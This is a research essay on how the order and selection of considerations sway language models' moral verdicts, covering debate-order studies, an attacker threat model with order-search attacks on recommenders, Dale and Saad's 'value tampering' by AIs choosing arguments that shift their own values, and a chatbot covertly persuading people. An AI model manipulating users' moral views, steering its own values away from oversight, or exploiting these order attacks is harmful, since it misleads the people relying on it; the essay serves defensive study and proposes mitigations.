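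*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses a design that could measure how strongly a model sticks to an earlier answer. In one condition, the researchers remind the model of its real earlier answer to a dilemma. In another, they present a made-up earlier answer, taken from those the model considers possible but doesn't prefer, and ask the model to justify it. If the model then defends an answer it never gave, the answer's presence in the text must be part of the reason, because the model never had its own reasons for it.

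### Reflective equilibrium

The method of reflective equilibrium in moral philosophy has the same problem. Philosophers often use the term for a temporary fit between principles and judgments about cases, which the next case may upset. It can also mean the final state that someone would reach after considering every argument. A temporary fit depends on what the person has considered so far, but it is less clear whether the final state would depend on the order of the arguments. A person might have several possible final states, or might never reach one because going back over old arguments kept changing their mind.

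Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, point out that the method of reflective equilibrium does not guarantee a unique result. When a principle conflicts with an intuition about a case, the method allows a person to ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or change how closely a case must fit it. Each choice can restrict later ones.

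To study this, they simulated agents that judge cases one at a time. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a standard case and a limit on how many features may differ from it. Once an agent accepts or rejects a case, that judgment is final, and any later change to the principle must be consistent with it.

An example shows how order can matter under these rules. Suppose an agent is deciding which of Dana's promises are binding, based on whether she said the promise aloud, whether her brother is counting on it, whether she made it freely, and whether she put it in writing. The standard promise is spoken, counted on, free and unwritten, and a promise is binding if it matches at least three of those four features. The agent now considers a promise that Dana made freely and her brother is counting on, but that she made only by text message. This promise matches only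 two features, but the agent has a strong intuition that it is binding, so the agent changes one feature of the standard to include it. The new standard could be a promise that is both spoken and written, or one that is neither, such as a nod.

In the next case, Dana has nodded, but Dana's brother no longer counts on the nod because he has found other helpers. This case matches three features and is binding if the agent made a nod its standard, but it matches only one and isn't binding if the agent chose the spoken and written promise. If this case had come before the text message, the agent would have rejected it under the original standard, and could no longer have made a nod its standard without reversing that judgment. Dana's nod can therefore be binding only if the text message comes first.

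In the full simulation, cases had five features, giving 32 possible cases and 128 possible equilibria, excluding the two in which an agent accepts everything or nothing. Ten agents with little in common reached almost ten different equilibria on average. A little randomness in how agents resolved conflicts was enough to separate them even when they saw the cases in the same order. Seeing the cases in different orders separated them further, although sharing a starting principle did more to keep agents together than sharing an order.

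Baumgaertner and Lassiter made judgments final partly to guarantee that every agent reaches some equilibrium. They argue that real people, who face more complications, should find it harder to reach any equilibrium. That is plausible, but making judgments final may make it harder for agents to reach the same equilibrium, because an agent that can never reopen a case can't undo the effect of having met it early. The simulation is therefore better evidence about reasoners who stick to their conclusions than about those who review them.

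### When different end points are acceptable

Path dependence may be harmless if every possible end point is acceptable. One person might conclude that Dana should keep her promise unless someone's health is at stake, and another that she should keep it unless her brother can easily find other help. Both principles rule out abandoning him on a whim, and reasonable people could hold either.

Legal systems based on precedent seem to tolerate a similar dependence on order. Judges must keep their rulings consistent with earlier ones, so the law can depend partly on which cases reached the courts first. Baumgaertner and Lassiter mention precedent as one way to bring different people's judgments together. They also quote Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who describe the opposing view that a good method should lead rational people who follow it perfectly to agree over time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter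 take no side on whether path dependence makes the resulting beliefs less justified.

The reply works only if an unacceptable conclusion can be recognised independently of the reasoning that produced it. The reasoning that leads a model to a cruel principle may also lead it to judge that principle acceptable. Fixed limits that apply to all reasoning would help, but somebody has to justify them separately.

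The reply is also more convincing for some disagreements than for others. If Dana may do either thing, and two models recommend different choices, neither is necessarily mistaken. But if one concludes that she must drive her friend and the other that she must not, they can't both be right. And even when several principles are acceptable, someone who selects arguments to change a model's values could determine which principle it applies when it answers users.

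### Speaking first or second

When models discuss a case, the speaking order determines whether each one gives its verdict before or after seeing the others' responses. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested this on the 1,000 posts that most divided human commenters on "Am I the Asshole?", the Reddit forum they also used in their rewording experiment. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now outdated.

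In the parallel format, both models answered independently, then saw each other's verdict and explanation before answering again. In the turn-by-turn format, the second model saw the first one's answer before giving its own. The models were instructed to prioritize finding the correct verdict over reaching agreement. Each discussion ended when they agreed or after four rounds. The table shows the results for the parallel format.

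| Pair | Agreed in round one | Never agreed | Changed their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 discussions with Gemini. But in the turn-by-turn format, it usually agreed with Claude when Claude spoke first, so nearly 90% of those discussions ended in the first round. Only about 40% did when GPT-4.1 spoke first.

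The researchers estimated how much each model sticks to its own verdict and how much it follows others. In simplified form, the model gives every possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = general preference for v + pull of the dilemma towards v + α × (1 if the model chose v last round, otherwise 0) + γ × (number of models that chose v earlier in this round)

The higher the score, the more likely the model is to choose that verdict. The full formula also counts other models' verdicts from previous rounds. The next table converts α and γ into odds ratios, where 1 means no effect.

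| Model | Repeating its own last verdict (α) | Following a verdict from the same round (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

If GPT-4.1 were evenly split between two verdicts, seeing the previous speaker choose one would raise its probability of choosing the same one to about 90%. This helps explain why the same model can keep its verdict in the parallel format but follow the other model when it speaks second. GPT-4.1 has already given a verdict when it sees Claude's in the parallel format, but not when it speaks second.

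Claude's ratio of 1.03 suggests that it ignored the previous speaker, but the 40% figure doesn't quite fit. The two models agreed 66% of the time when they answered independently, so Claude seems to have disagreed with GPT more often after seeing its verdict. An average over several opponents could hide this, and the instructions for the two formats also differed slightly. DeepSeek V3.2, which the researchers tested separately, did tend to move away from the previous speaker. Its odds of choosing a verdict roughly halved when the previous speaker had chosen it.

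Speaking order could also change the outcome of a discussion. When all three models took turns, they almost always agreed in the end. If GPT spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of posts ended with GPT's usual verdict, which blamed only the other party. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each discussion only once, so some individual verdicts would probably change in a rerun. When they asked GPT-4.1 about the same posts on its own, its answers matched its first verdicts in the parallel format about 86% of the time. But random variation can't plausibly explain a gap between 40% and 90% over 1,000 posts.

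The cause of the gap is less clear. Each speaker gave a verdict and up to two paragraphs of explanation, so Claude's arguments may have influenced GPT's verdict, or GPT may have just copied Claude's verdict. An experimenter could show the second model the explanation with the verdict removed. If GPT still agreed as often, the arguments would be a more likely cause.

### Drift in longer discussions

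A long discussion can also push models in a consistent direction, whatever the order of speakers. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had two or three copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas for up to six rounds. All six models were more willing in groups than alone to harm one person directly for the benefit of several, though GPT-4.1 showed this clearly only in groups of three. Across the models, the log-odds of a higher acceptability rating rose by 0.59 on these dilemmas, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 64%. Ratings didn't change significantly on dilemmas where the harm was indirect. A shift like this could lead discussions to the same end point whatever path they take, so it isn't evidence of path dependence.

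*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) compared models' answers before and after ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. In a further test with one-sided persuasion, the models' stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while their choices of action kept shifting as the conversation continued.

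The levelling off is weak evidence against a process in which each conclusion makes the next shift larger, because a yes-or-no belief that has already flipped can't move further in the same direction, even if the model becomes more confident. Geng and colleagues also didn't present the same arguments in different orders, so their results show that long conversations change answers, but not whether the order of the arguments affects them.

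### Five-step dilemmas

In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 3,302 five-step dilemmas. At each step, the model chose between two actions that represented different values, with the earlier steps and its own earlier choices still in the prompt. In one dilemma, the user is short of money and finds a wallet full of cash. A stranger then demands it, a distressed person says the cash was for a child's medical treatment, that person threatens violence, and finally a police officer arrives.

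For each value, the researchers scored how often a model chose the action that stood for it, from −0.5 (never) to +0.5 (always). Most preferences kept their direction from the first step to the last but changed in strength. Care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 in every model. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for fairness rose from +0.026 to +0.182, and GPT-4o's aversion to liberty weakened from −0.232 to −0.164. The researchers write that every model kept its initial directions, but they also report reversals on sanctity, the value of purity and sacredness, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's change from +0.02 to −0.083.

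These results count somewhat against a strong general drift. If every choice had pushed a model much further in the same direction, its average priorities would probably have changed more over five steps. But the average covers thousands of dilemmas, so opposite shifts could cancel out. If early choices pushed a model towards care in half of the dilemmas and away from it in the other half, the overall score would hardly move.

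The design also prevents much of the feedback that path dependence needs. The story follows a fixed script, so a model that chooses to hand over the wallet at the third step is told at the fourth that "you" refused. Its earlier choice stays in the prompt but doesn't affect the story. Each step also adds new facts, which can justify a different verdict, and involves a conflict between different values. Fairness may score higher at the fifth step only because it is compared with a weaker value there.

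Wu and colleagues compared three ways of presenting the steps. They report that models applied a single principle more rigidly when given all five steps at once, favoured care when given each step in isolation, and adjusted more gradually when given the steps one by one. But a model given only the fourth step lacks the facts from the first three. None of the versions presents the same information in a different order, and most of these stories wouldn't make sense if reordered.

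### Preferences that go in circles

The study does contain another possible source of path dependence, which needs no order bias at all. In a second analysis, using a different list of values, GLM-4-Air favoured self-direction over conformity 65% of the time, conformity over stimulation 77% of the time, and stimulation over self-direction 80% of the time. If a model with these preferences compares two values and then compares the winner with the third, the order decides the result:

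| First comparison | Winner | Then compared with | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction and conformity | Self-direction | Stimulation | Stimulation |
| Conformity and stimulation | Conformity | Self-direction | Self-direction |
| Stimulation and self-direction | Stimulation | Conformity | Conformity |

Any of the three values can win, even though the model judges each pair the same way every time. Reviewing the comparisons might not help, because the preferences form a circle in which each value loses to one of the others. But the percentages come from different dilemmas, so the circle might disappear if the model compared all three values in the same situation.

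Newer models such as GPT-5.2 can also have inconsistent preferences. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, only 36 of 60 sets of choices met the researchers' standard for a consistent ranking. The study also shows that reversing the options changes whole rankings of principles. This makes it the closest study to the missing experiment, in which a model would use each conclusion as a premise for the next, but here each choice was separate.

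### The missing experiment

A brief search found no study that gave a current model the same long series of moral arguments in different orders. An experiment could use ten arguments about promises, each of which makes sense on its own. The model would read one argument per turn and state its current principle after each. The researchers would run the series in twenty random orders, and also run one order twenty times to measure how much the model's principles vary when the order stays the same.

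If the final principles varied much more across orders than across repeats of the same order, the researchers could check which arguments best predict the final principle. If the last few do, the model is mostly giving more weight to what it read most recently. If the first few do, its early conclusions are probably shaping how it reads the rest. Finally, the researchers could ask the model to review all ten arguments together after each run and see whether it reaches the same principle regardless of the original order.

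## What a malicious actor could gain

Order and wording can change a model's verdict by accident, but they become a security problem when someone arranges the material to get a particular verdict. For example, Dana's brother could try to sway a model's answer about whether she should keep her promise by choosing which consideration it reads last, without lying or leaving anything out.

### Who controls the presentation

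| Actor | What they control | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| User | The wording, order and timing of messages | Approval for something they have already decided, or a reply to show someone else |
| Business that deploys the model | The standing instructions, the answer format and the order in which a form collects information | Advice that favours its products or discourages complaints |
| Author of a document the model reads | The order and wording inside that document | A favourable judgment of a person, company or proposal |
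| Another AI agent | Its own messages and the order in which it passes on results | Agreement to an action that its operator wants |

Some of these actors can exploit order effects more easily than others. In Tennant and colleagues' simulated conversations, verdicts moved towards the later consideration on average only when the two considerations came in separate messages. A user or another agent can easily spread considerations over several messages, and a business can design a form that does so. A document usually reaches the model as one block of text, so its author would probably have to rely more on wording.

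The business deploying the model has the most durable control, because its instructions apply to every customer. It can also decide whether the model gives a verdict or only offers support. A user who sees only the chat window may not know these instructions exist.

Another agent may gain less than expected from exploiting order effects. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) studied debates in which models saw each other's answers. On a set of difficult science questions, the order of those answers had little effect, while the wording of the prompt and the number of agents changed the results. But science questions have correct answers, and speaking order did matter when GPT-4.1 and Claude debated moral disputes.

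### Why it is hard to notice

A safety filter typically checks a text for something objectionable, such as a false claim or a forbidden request, so it finds nothing when every consideration is true and relevant. A person who reads a single conversation also sees only fair points and a sensible answer. To detect the problem, someone has to compare the model's verdict with the one it would have given if the same considerations had come in a different order.

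Some tests would miss manipulation through framing. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, 37.9% of the dilemmas kept their verdicts after trivial edits but flipped when the point of view changed. The versions with a changed point of view also used different answer labels, which may explain some of those flips. Still, a business that tested its model only with trivial edits, such as changing the weather in a story, would have classed these dilemmas as stable.

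Even a proven order effect doesn't prove bad intent. People often tell stories in a way that favours themselves, and lawyers arrange their arguments deliberately. But a judge knows that each lawyer is partisan and hears from both sides, while a model advising Dana's brother receives only his account. The same paper raises the concern that, even without malice, verdicts may unfairly favour people who are good at presenting their case.

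### How much the order is worth

Suppose a model judges 100 cases, each with one consideration for an action and one against it. The actor wants the model to recommend the action. In 18 cases the verdict follows whichever consideration comes last, and in four it follows whichever comes first. The other 78 verdicts stay the same in both orders, and half of them favour the action. These numbers are illustrative.

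| Type of case | Cases | Favourable if the argument for comes last | Favourable if it comes first | Favourable on average in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favourable | 39 | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Always unfavourable | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the later consideration | 18 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Follows the earlier consideration | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 57 | 43 | 50 |

Putting the favoured consideration last raises the share of favourable verdicts by 14 percentage points compared with putting it first, and by 7 points compared with a random order. If r is the share of cases that follow the later consideration and p the share that follow the earlier one, these gains are r − p and (r − p)/2 respectively.

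How much Dana's brother gains by controlling the order depends on what would have happened otherwise. He gains 14 points if Dana would have arranged it in her own favour, and about 7 if nobody would have thought about it.

The flip rate in this example is r + p, or 22%, which is higher than either gain. If the verdict followed the later consideration in 11 cases and the earlier one in 11, the flip rate would still be 22%, but an actor who always put the favoured argument last would gain nothing. Random variation between runs also raises the flip rate without adding to the gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped in about 22% of cases, and the regression results of Tennant and colleagues imply a gain for that model of at most about 11 points over the opposite order, or between 5 and 6 over a random one.

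A gain of this size is hard to detect from outside. Even an auditor who knew that a random order would produce 50% favourable verdicts would need about 400 verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 57% at the 5% significance level, and few individual users would ever see that many.

### Trying many orders

An actor who can see the verdict before using it can exploit the bias without knowing its direction. In the example, they could try both orders of each case and keep the better result. They would then get a favourable verdict in all 22 cases that depend on order, for a total of 61 favourable verdicts. That is four more than they would get by always putting the favoured consideration last, and 11 more than with a random order.

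A longer list of considerations gives a malicious actor many more orders to try. Two considerations have only two possible orders, but five have 120 and ten have more than 3.6 million. If a share q of the orders leads to a verdict the actor wants, the chance of finding at least one such order in n random tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of orders that work | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
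| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a model's answers vary between runs, someone can also get the verdict they want by rerunning an identical prompt. An experiment on whether reordering the prompt helps them get it should therefore compare 50 different orders with 50 reruns of the same order.

*Ranked by Position* (Zhang, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested whether an attacker could promote an item in a recommendation system by searching for a favorable list order. In these systems, a language model sorts 25 products or films by how well they suit a user. The attacker could change only the order in which the items were listed. For each list, the researchers chose a target item that the records gave no reason to recommend and tried 50 random orders. They counted a success if the model ranked the item outside the top five on average but in the top five for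 at least one order.

With Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the search succeeded for 12% of films, 30% of fashion items and 48% of books. The highest rate across eight models was 57%. A version of the system built to ignore the order of the list had a success rate at or close to zero, so the order was responsible. Sampling noise can't explain the result, because the system ranked the items by the model's probabilities instead of having the model write an answer. Success rose steadily with the number of tries.

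Larger models weren't consistently safer, but the largest in the comparison had only 14 billion parameters. Product type mattered more than model size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that position has more influence when the content gives the model less information to use, but say their comparison doesn't establish this as the cause.

Other researchers have studied the same kind of search in different settings. *PEARL* (2025) treats the order of worked examples in a prompt as a contest between a malicious user and a model provider, and considers attackers with limited or unlimited tries. *The Power of Order* (2026) looks for the most damaging order of the rows and columns in a table. Finding the worst order is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large tables, and the researchers developed a more practical search.

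Both papers distinguish performance on a random order from performance on the worst order. A model could do well on random orders and still be easy for a determined attacker to mislead. None of these three papers tested moral questions. The published flip rates for moral questions come from a few fixed versions of each case, so they don't show how often a long search for a version that flips the answer would succeed.

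### Why close cases carry most of the risk

Suppose that 30 of the 100 illustrative cases are close and that all 22 order-dependent cases are among them. Putting the favoured consideration last instead of first then raises the share of favourable verdicts in the close cases by 47 percentage points (14 out of 30) and does not change the verdict in the other 70. The average gain across all 100 cases, 14 points, does not show this difference.

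For a single low-stakes decision, this seems to make the threat fairly harmless. If the considerations about Dana's Saturday are almost balanced, neither choice would be terrible, so it hardly matters that her brother swayed the decision.

Framing can do harm even if it only changes a model's answers in close cases, especially when the same party benefits every time. A business that uses a model to settle complaints could win most of the close ones, even though each decision looked defensible by itself. Close cases can also have high stakes, such as when two patients need the same kidney. And a case that the model's reasoning treats as close may be clear to a well-informed person, because the model may have misinterpreted one of the considerations.

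### What limits the actor

Someone who can't test the model has to guess the direction of its bias, which varies between models and formats. In the film recommendations, items did best in early-middle positions and worse at the start or towards the end of the list. An attacker who put the target last, expecting a recency effect, would have hurt its chances. Cues in the wording can also backfire, as they did for the narrators who defended themselves on Reddit.

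In the illustrative example, an actor who guesses the direction of the bias correctly gains 7 points over a random order, and one who guesses wrong loses 7. With a 75% chance of guessing correctly, the actor's expected gain is 3.5 points (0.75 × 7 − 0.25 × 7).

A malicious actor's chance of success also depends on the verdict they want, because late arguments in favour of an action barely raised Claude Opus 4.6's support for it. In clear cases, even a correct guess rarely changes the verdict.

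Users can get around some of these limits by testing, since they can start a new conversation for each attempt. A document's author has a harder time because they may not know which model will read it, what instructions the model has, or what else is in the prompt. An order that worked before may also stop working after the model is updated. If the system shuffles the considerations before the model reads them, the actor cannot control their order.

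A search of research papers found no real-world case of someone reordering material to steer a model's moral verdict, but it didn't cover news or incident reports. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since a successful attempt would look like an ordinary conversation.

### Choosing which arguments a model meets

An actor who can leave considerations out has much more power than one who can only reorder them. In the first worked example about Dana, the appointment has a weight of +1.1 and the promise −0.9, and reversing their order moved the probability that she should drive her friend between 47% and 62%. A model given only the promise would put it at 29%, and one given only the appointment would put it at 75%. Omission works even on an unbiased model, because the model can't weigh a reason it isn't given.

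Selecting which arguments a model sees is more serious when the arguments concern the model's values instead of a single case. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines this problem for evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped some of our values but doesn't track moral truth, so we lack justification for those values. Dale and Saad compare this to learning that someone gave you a pill that makes you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it.

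Dale and Saad argue that developers can't keep a capable AI away from arguments for changing its values, because it would probably find them or work them out. Training it to ignore them all is also likely to fail, and could make it miss a sound reason to change. If it accepted them all, it could quickly lose values it ought to keep. The remaining option is to train it to respond to some of the arguments and not others, which creates what Dale and Saad call value tampering.

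In value tampering, an AI influences its own values by choosing which arguments to look for. For instance, a system might prefer values that are easier to satisfy and seek out the debunking arguments most likely to lead it to them. Dale and Saad point out that people also try to change their own goals, as when an addict seeks help. They add that a system with some freedom in how it responds to each argument might withstand any single one but still become misaligned after a series of them.

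A malicious actor could get a system to abandon a value by selecting which arguments it sees, even if their order has no effect. Suppose the system abandons a value once the net weight of the arguments against it reaches 1.0, and each argument weighs 0.3. Four arguments against the value add up to 1.2, which is enough. Reordering them wouldn't change the total, but replacing two of them with equally strong arguments for the value would bring it to zero.

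In Dale and Saad's account, the AI itself chooses what it reads. If it can change its values this way, an outside actor who chooses what it reads may be able to change them too. This is a natural extension of their argument, and the paper comes close to it when it suggests training one AI, as a safety test, to produce arguments that push other AIs into misaligned actions.

Dale and Saad accept that a reasonable agent should change its values in response to good arguments, but they think it is safer for an AI to change too little than too much. Responding badly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while responding well wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. They also want human overseers to be able to correct the AI, so that its caution doesn't make its mistakes permanent. The overseers would still have to decide which changes count as corrections.

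Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree. One member might be utilitarian, another follow strict moral rules, and a third defend common-sense morality. They hope that an argument that misleads one member won't mislead the others, so that the parliament does nothing instead of something terrible. They acknowledge that doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example on a motorway.

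One proposed small trial of a voting panel uses three copies of GPT-4 with different fine-tuning. These copies might well share an order bias even if their moral views differ. Using separate models may not solve this, since all four that Tennant and colleagues tested moved towards the consideration presented later. If every panel member reads the arguments in the same order, an actor who controls that order could influence several votes at once.

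### From a steered model to people

An AI's moral verdict matters more if people adopt it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change how people judge moral violations. Their final sample was 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants rated eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

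After rating each situation, the participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the situation and covertly tried to change the rating. If the rating was above 5, it was instructed to emphasise mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or harm that could still be undone. If the rating was below 5, it was instructed to emphasise serious harms and neglected duties. If the rating was 5, one of these two instructions was chosen at random. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

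| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot was pushing, but on average they stayed on the same side of the midpoint. People who thought an act was fairly bad still thought so afterwards, only less strongly. The chatbot also had no consistent effect on how much punishment they thought the person who did it deserved.

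The evidence for the immediate effect is stronger than the evidence for the lasting one. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings also tend to move that way when people simply answer again. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral rounds into high and low initial ratings. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings the chatbot targeted did. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings from the neutral rounds fell as well. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted, but this fall closed some of the gap between the two conditions.

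The ratings just after the conversation and at the follow-up didn't differ significantly, although the paper describes the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks. The evidence that people failed to notice the manipulation is indirect. They rated the two chatbots as equally likable and convincing, which doesn't show whether they suspected that one of them was trying to change their mind. A chatbot that discussed the same situations without trying to persuade anyone would have been a better comparison than one that talked about pets.

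The experiment tested selection and emphasis, since the chatbot chose which considerations to raise and nobody varied their order. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade, while a model steered by the order of material in its prompt may only give its verdict and explain it. But that explanation could easily have a similar effect, because the model will probably emphasise the considerations that support its verdict.

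The number of people affected would depend on how often they follow the model. Suppose an actor gains 14 extra favourable verdicts per 100 conversations, and three in ten of the people who receive them adopt a view they would otherwise have rejected. The actor then changes 42,000 minds per million conversations. These numbers are illustrative, and the 14-point gain applies only if the opposite order would otherwise have been used.

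The actor also needs the answer to reach other people. A user who arranges a prompt to get approval mostly influences their own decision, unless they show the answer to someone else. A business that sets the order of the prompt for all its customers could influence people who never learn that anyone chose that order.

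## Designing the order of presentation

If the order of a prompt can change a verdict, a developer can take control of the order away from the prompt's writer. The developer could split the user's text into separate considerations, then use software to control how the model reads them. The table lists five ways to do this, plus a more contested proposal, with the number of model calls each would need for a case with five considerations.

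| Procedure | Calls | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers over several orders | 5 to 10 | Studies of moral choices and of text scoring |
| Withhold a verdict when the orders disagree | 2 or more | Studies of models comparing two answers |
| Draw one order at random | 1 | Common in practice, little tested on its own |
| Put everything in one message | 1 | A study of moral dilemmas with two considerations each |
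| Rate each consideration separately | 5 | Only indirect, from text scoring |
| Choose one order on purpose | 1 | A proposal, with indirect evidence from courts |

Most of these procedures depend on splitting the text into separate reasons, which is difficult. "She promised, but her friend is ill" doesn't divide cleanly, because "but" already ranks the two reasons. If a model does the splitting, it reads the text in its original order, so the author can still influence what the model leaves out or how it words the list.

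Telling the model to ignore the order would take much less work, but it barely helped when Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* They tested six open-weight models that scored stories, summaries and chatbot answers by choosing from a list of described scores. The models favoured scores at certain positions in the list, and the instruction reduced the researchers' measure of this preference only from 0.377 to 0.373.

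### Averaging over several orders

With two considerations, a system can run both orders and average the results. Five considerations have 120 possible orders, which is too many to run for every question, so the system has to run a sample of them. Here are five considerations about Dana's Saturday, with invented weights in log-odds, where positive weights favour driving her friend.

- A: Her friend will otherwise miss the hospital appointment (+1.1).
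- B: Dana promised to help her brother (−0.9).
- C: Her brother must hand back his keys that evening (−0.4).
- D: Her brother helped Dana move last year (−0.4).
- E: Her friend is nervous about going alone (+0.3).

The weights add up to −0.3, so an unbiased reader would narrowly favour helping her brother. A model that gives full weight to the last consideration and 70% weight to the others would get a total of 0.7 × (−0.3) plus 0.3 times the weight of the last consideration.

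| Order | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | −0.12 | Help her brother |
| B C D E A | +0.12 | Drive her friend |
| C D E A B | −0.48 | Help her brother |
| D E A B C | −0.33 | Help her brother |
| E A B C D | −0.33 | Help her brother |
| Average | −0.23 | Help her brother |

Each order moves the first letter of the previous one to the end, so every consideration appears once in each position. All 120 possible orders would also average −0.23, because each consideration comes last in exactly 24 of them. The five orders give the same average as all 120 for any bias that multiplies a consideration's weight by an amount that depends only on its position.

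The sample fails when a consideration's influence depends on what comes just before it. B directly follows A in four of the five orders, but in only a fifth of all 120 possible orders. If A is a hospital appointment and B is a promise that seems less important right after it, the average gives that effect too much weight. Xu and colleagues add the five reversed orders, which puts A before B exactly half the time, but A and C are still never adjacent. A different set of ten fixes this: AEBDC, BACED, CBDAE, DCEBA and EDACB, together with their reverses, place every consideration directly after every other one exactly twice. This set still can't cover every sequence of three or more considerations.

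A small sample can also miss rare orders that change the verdict. If 12 of the 120 orders change it, a random sample of five will miss all 12 about 58% of the time. This is a bigger problem for an auditor looking for weaknesses than for a system that reorders everything it receives.

Xu and colleagues ran the closest test of such sampling. They used ten balanced orders of the five scores and measured how much this improved the models' agreement with human ratings. Three balanced orders produced 70% of the improvement and five produced 87%, but repeating one fixed order ten times produced only 8%. Extra calls therefore helped mainly when the order changed. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, with no detectable difference in 10 of 12 comparisons.

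These results are about text quality, where human ratings can serve as a standard, and agreement improved mainly for models with a strong bias. Moral verdicts often have no such standard, so averaging can make them steadier without showing that they are better. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), researchers gave models a moral questionnaire with its six-point scale running in both directions, and the two versions could produce different scores. They average the two scores because they can't tell which is closer to the model's actual profile, and they don't claim that the average is closer.

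Averaging also leaves no obvious explanation to show the user. Five runs about Dana produce five explanations, one of which supports the opposite verdict. If the system shows her just one, that explanation still comes from a run that used one particular order.

### Withholding a verdict

A stricter rule would give a verdict only if the same five runs all agreed. Since one order favours the drive, Dana would get no verdict under this rule, whereas a system that averaged the runs would tell her to help her brother. With no verdict, she would know that the model's answer is unreliable here, but she would still have to decide what to do on Saturday.

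Researchers already use this rule when a model compares two answers. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), an answer wins only if GPT-5.1 picks it in both orders, and any disagreement counts as a tie. This can produce many ties. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent judgments in 25% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

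*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the rule's drawbacks in five older models. On 400 pairs of chatbot answers, the rule produced ties for Claude Sonnet 4 in 32.8% of cases. A prompt asking for step-by-step analysis and scores on several criteria reduced this to 12.5%. On about 200 harder pairs, in which one answer was clearly better but the other had superficial appeal, the rule reduced the share of correct judgments.

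| Model | One order | Both orders must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% |

The drops for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were smaller and not significant. Soumik concludes that the rule discards correct verdicts on clear-cut cases. That's true, but the benchmark counts every tie as an error. A verdict that changes when two answers swap positions was also partly luck, even when it was correct. Whether the loss matters depends on what happens to the withheld cases.

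Random variation makes the rule stricter than it looks. If each run has a 5% chance of departing from the model's usual verdict, two runs will disagree 9.5% of the time and five runs will not all agree 23% of the time, even with no order effect. A system could instead require only four of five runs to agree, but then Dana's close case would get a verdict.

Withholding a verdict can also favour one side. If a business uses a model to settle complaints and gives no refund for undecided ones, it gains whenever the model's verdict changes with the order. The rule therefore needs to specify where undecided cases go. Huang recommends that a deployment escalate the 1 to 2% of free-text answers that commit to neither course instead of forcing a choice. Undecided cases could go to human reviewers, but people show order effects too, so the reviewers should receive the material in varying orders.

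### Cheaper procedures

A system limited to one call can randomize the order. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives code that randomly picks which of two answers the model sees first, then translates the verdict back to the original labels. Nobody can then reserve the favourable position. In the earlier illustration with 100 cases, this removes the 7-point advantage of always putting one's own argument last. The verdict still depends on the order in 22 cases, so chance now decides them, which is fair across many users but arbitrary for each of them.

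A user who can resubmit a case can exploit random ordering. A fifth of the orders in Dana's case favour the drive, so if her friend submits it ten times and each attempt gets a new random order, the chance of at least one favourable verdict is 89%. The system could save the first order and reuse it, but it would have to recognise a reworded version as the same case. Averaging is harder to exploit this way because each attempt already covers several orders.

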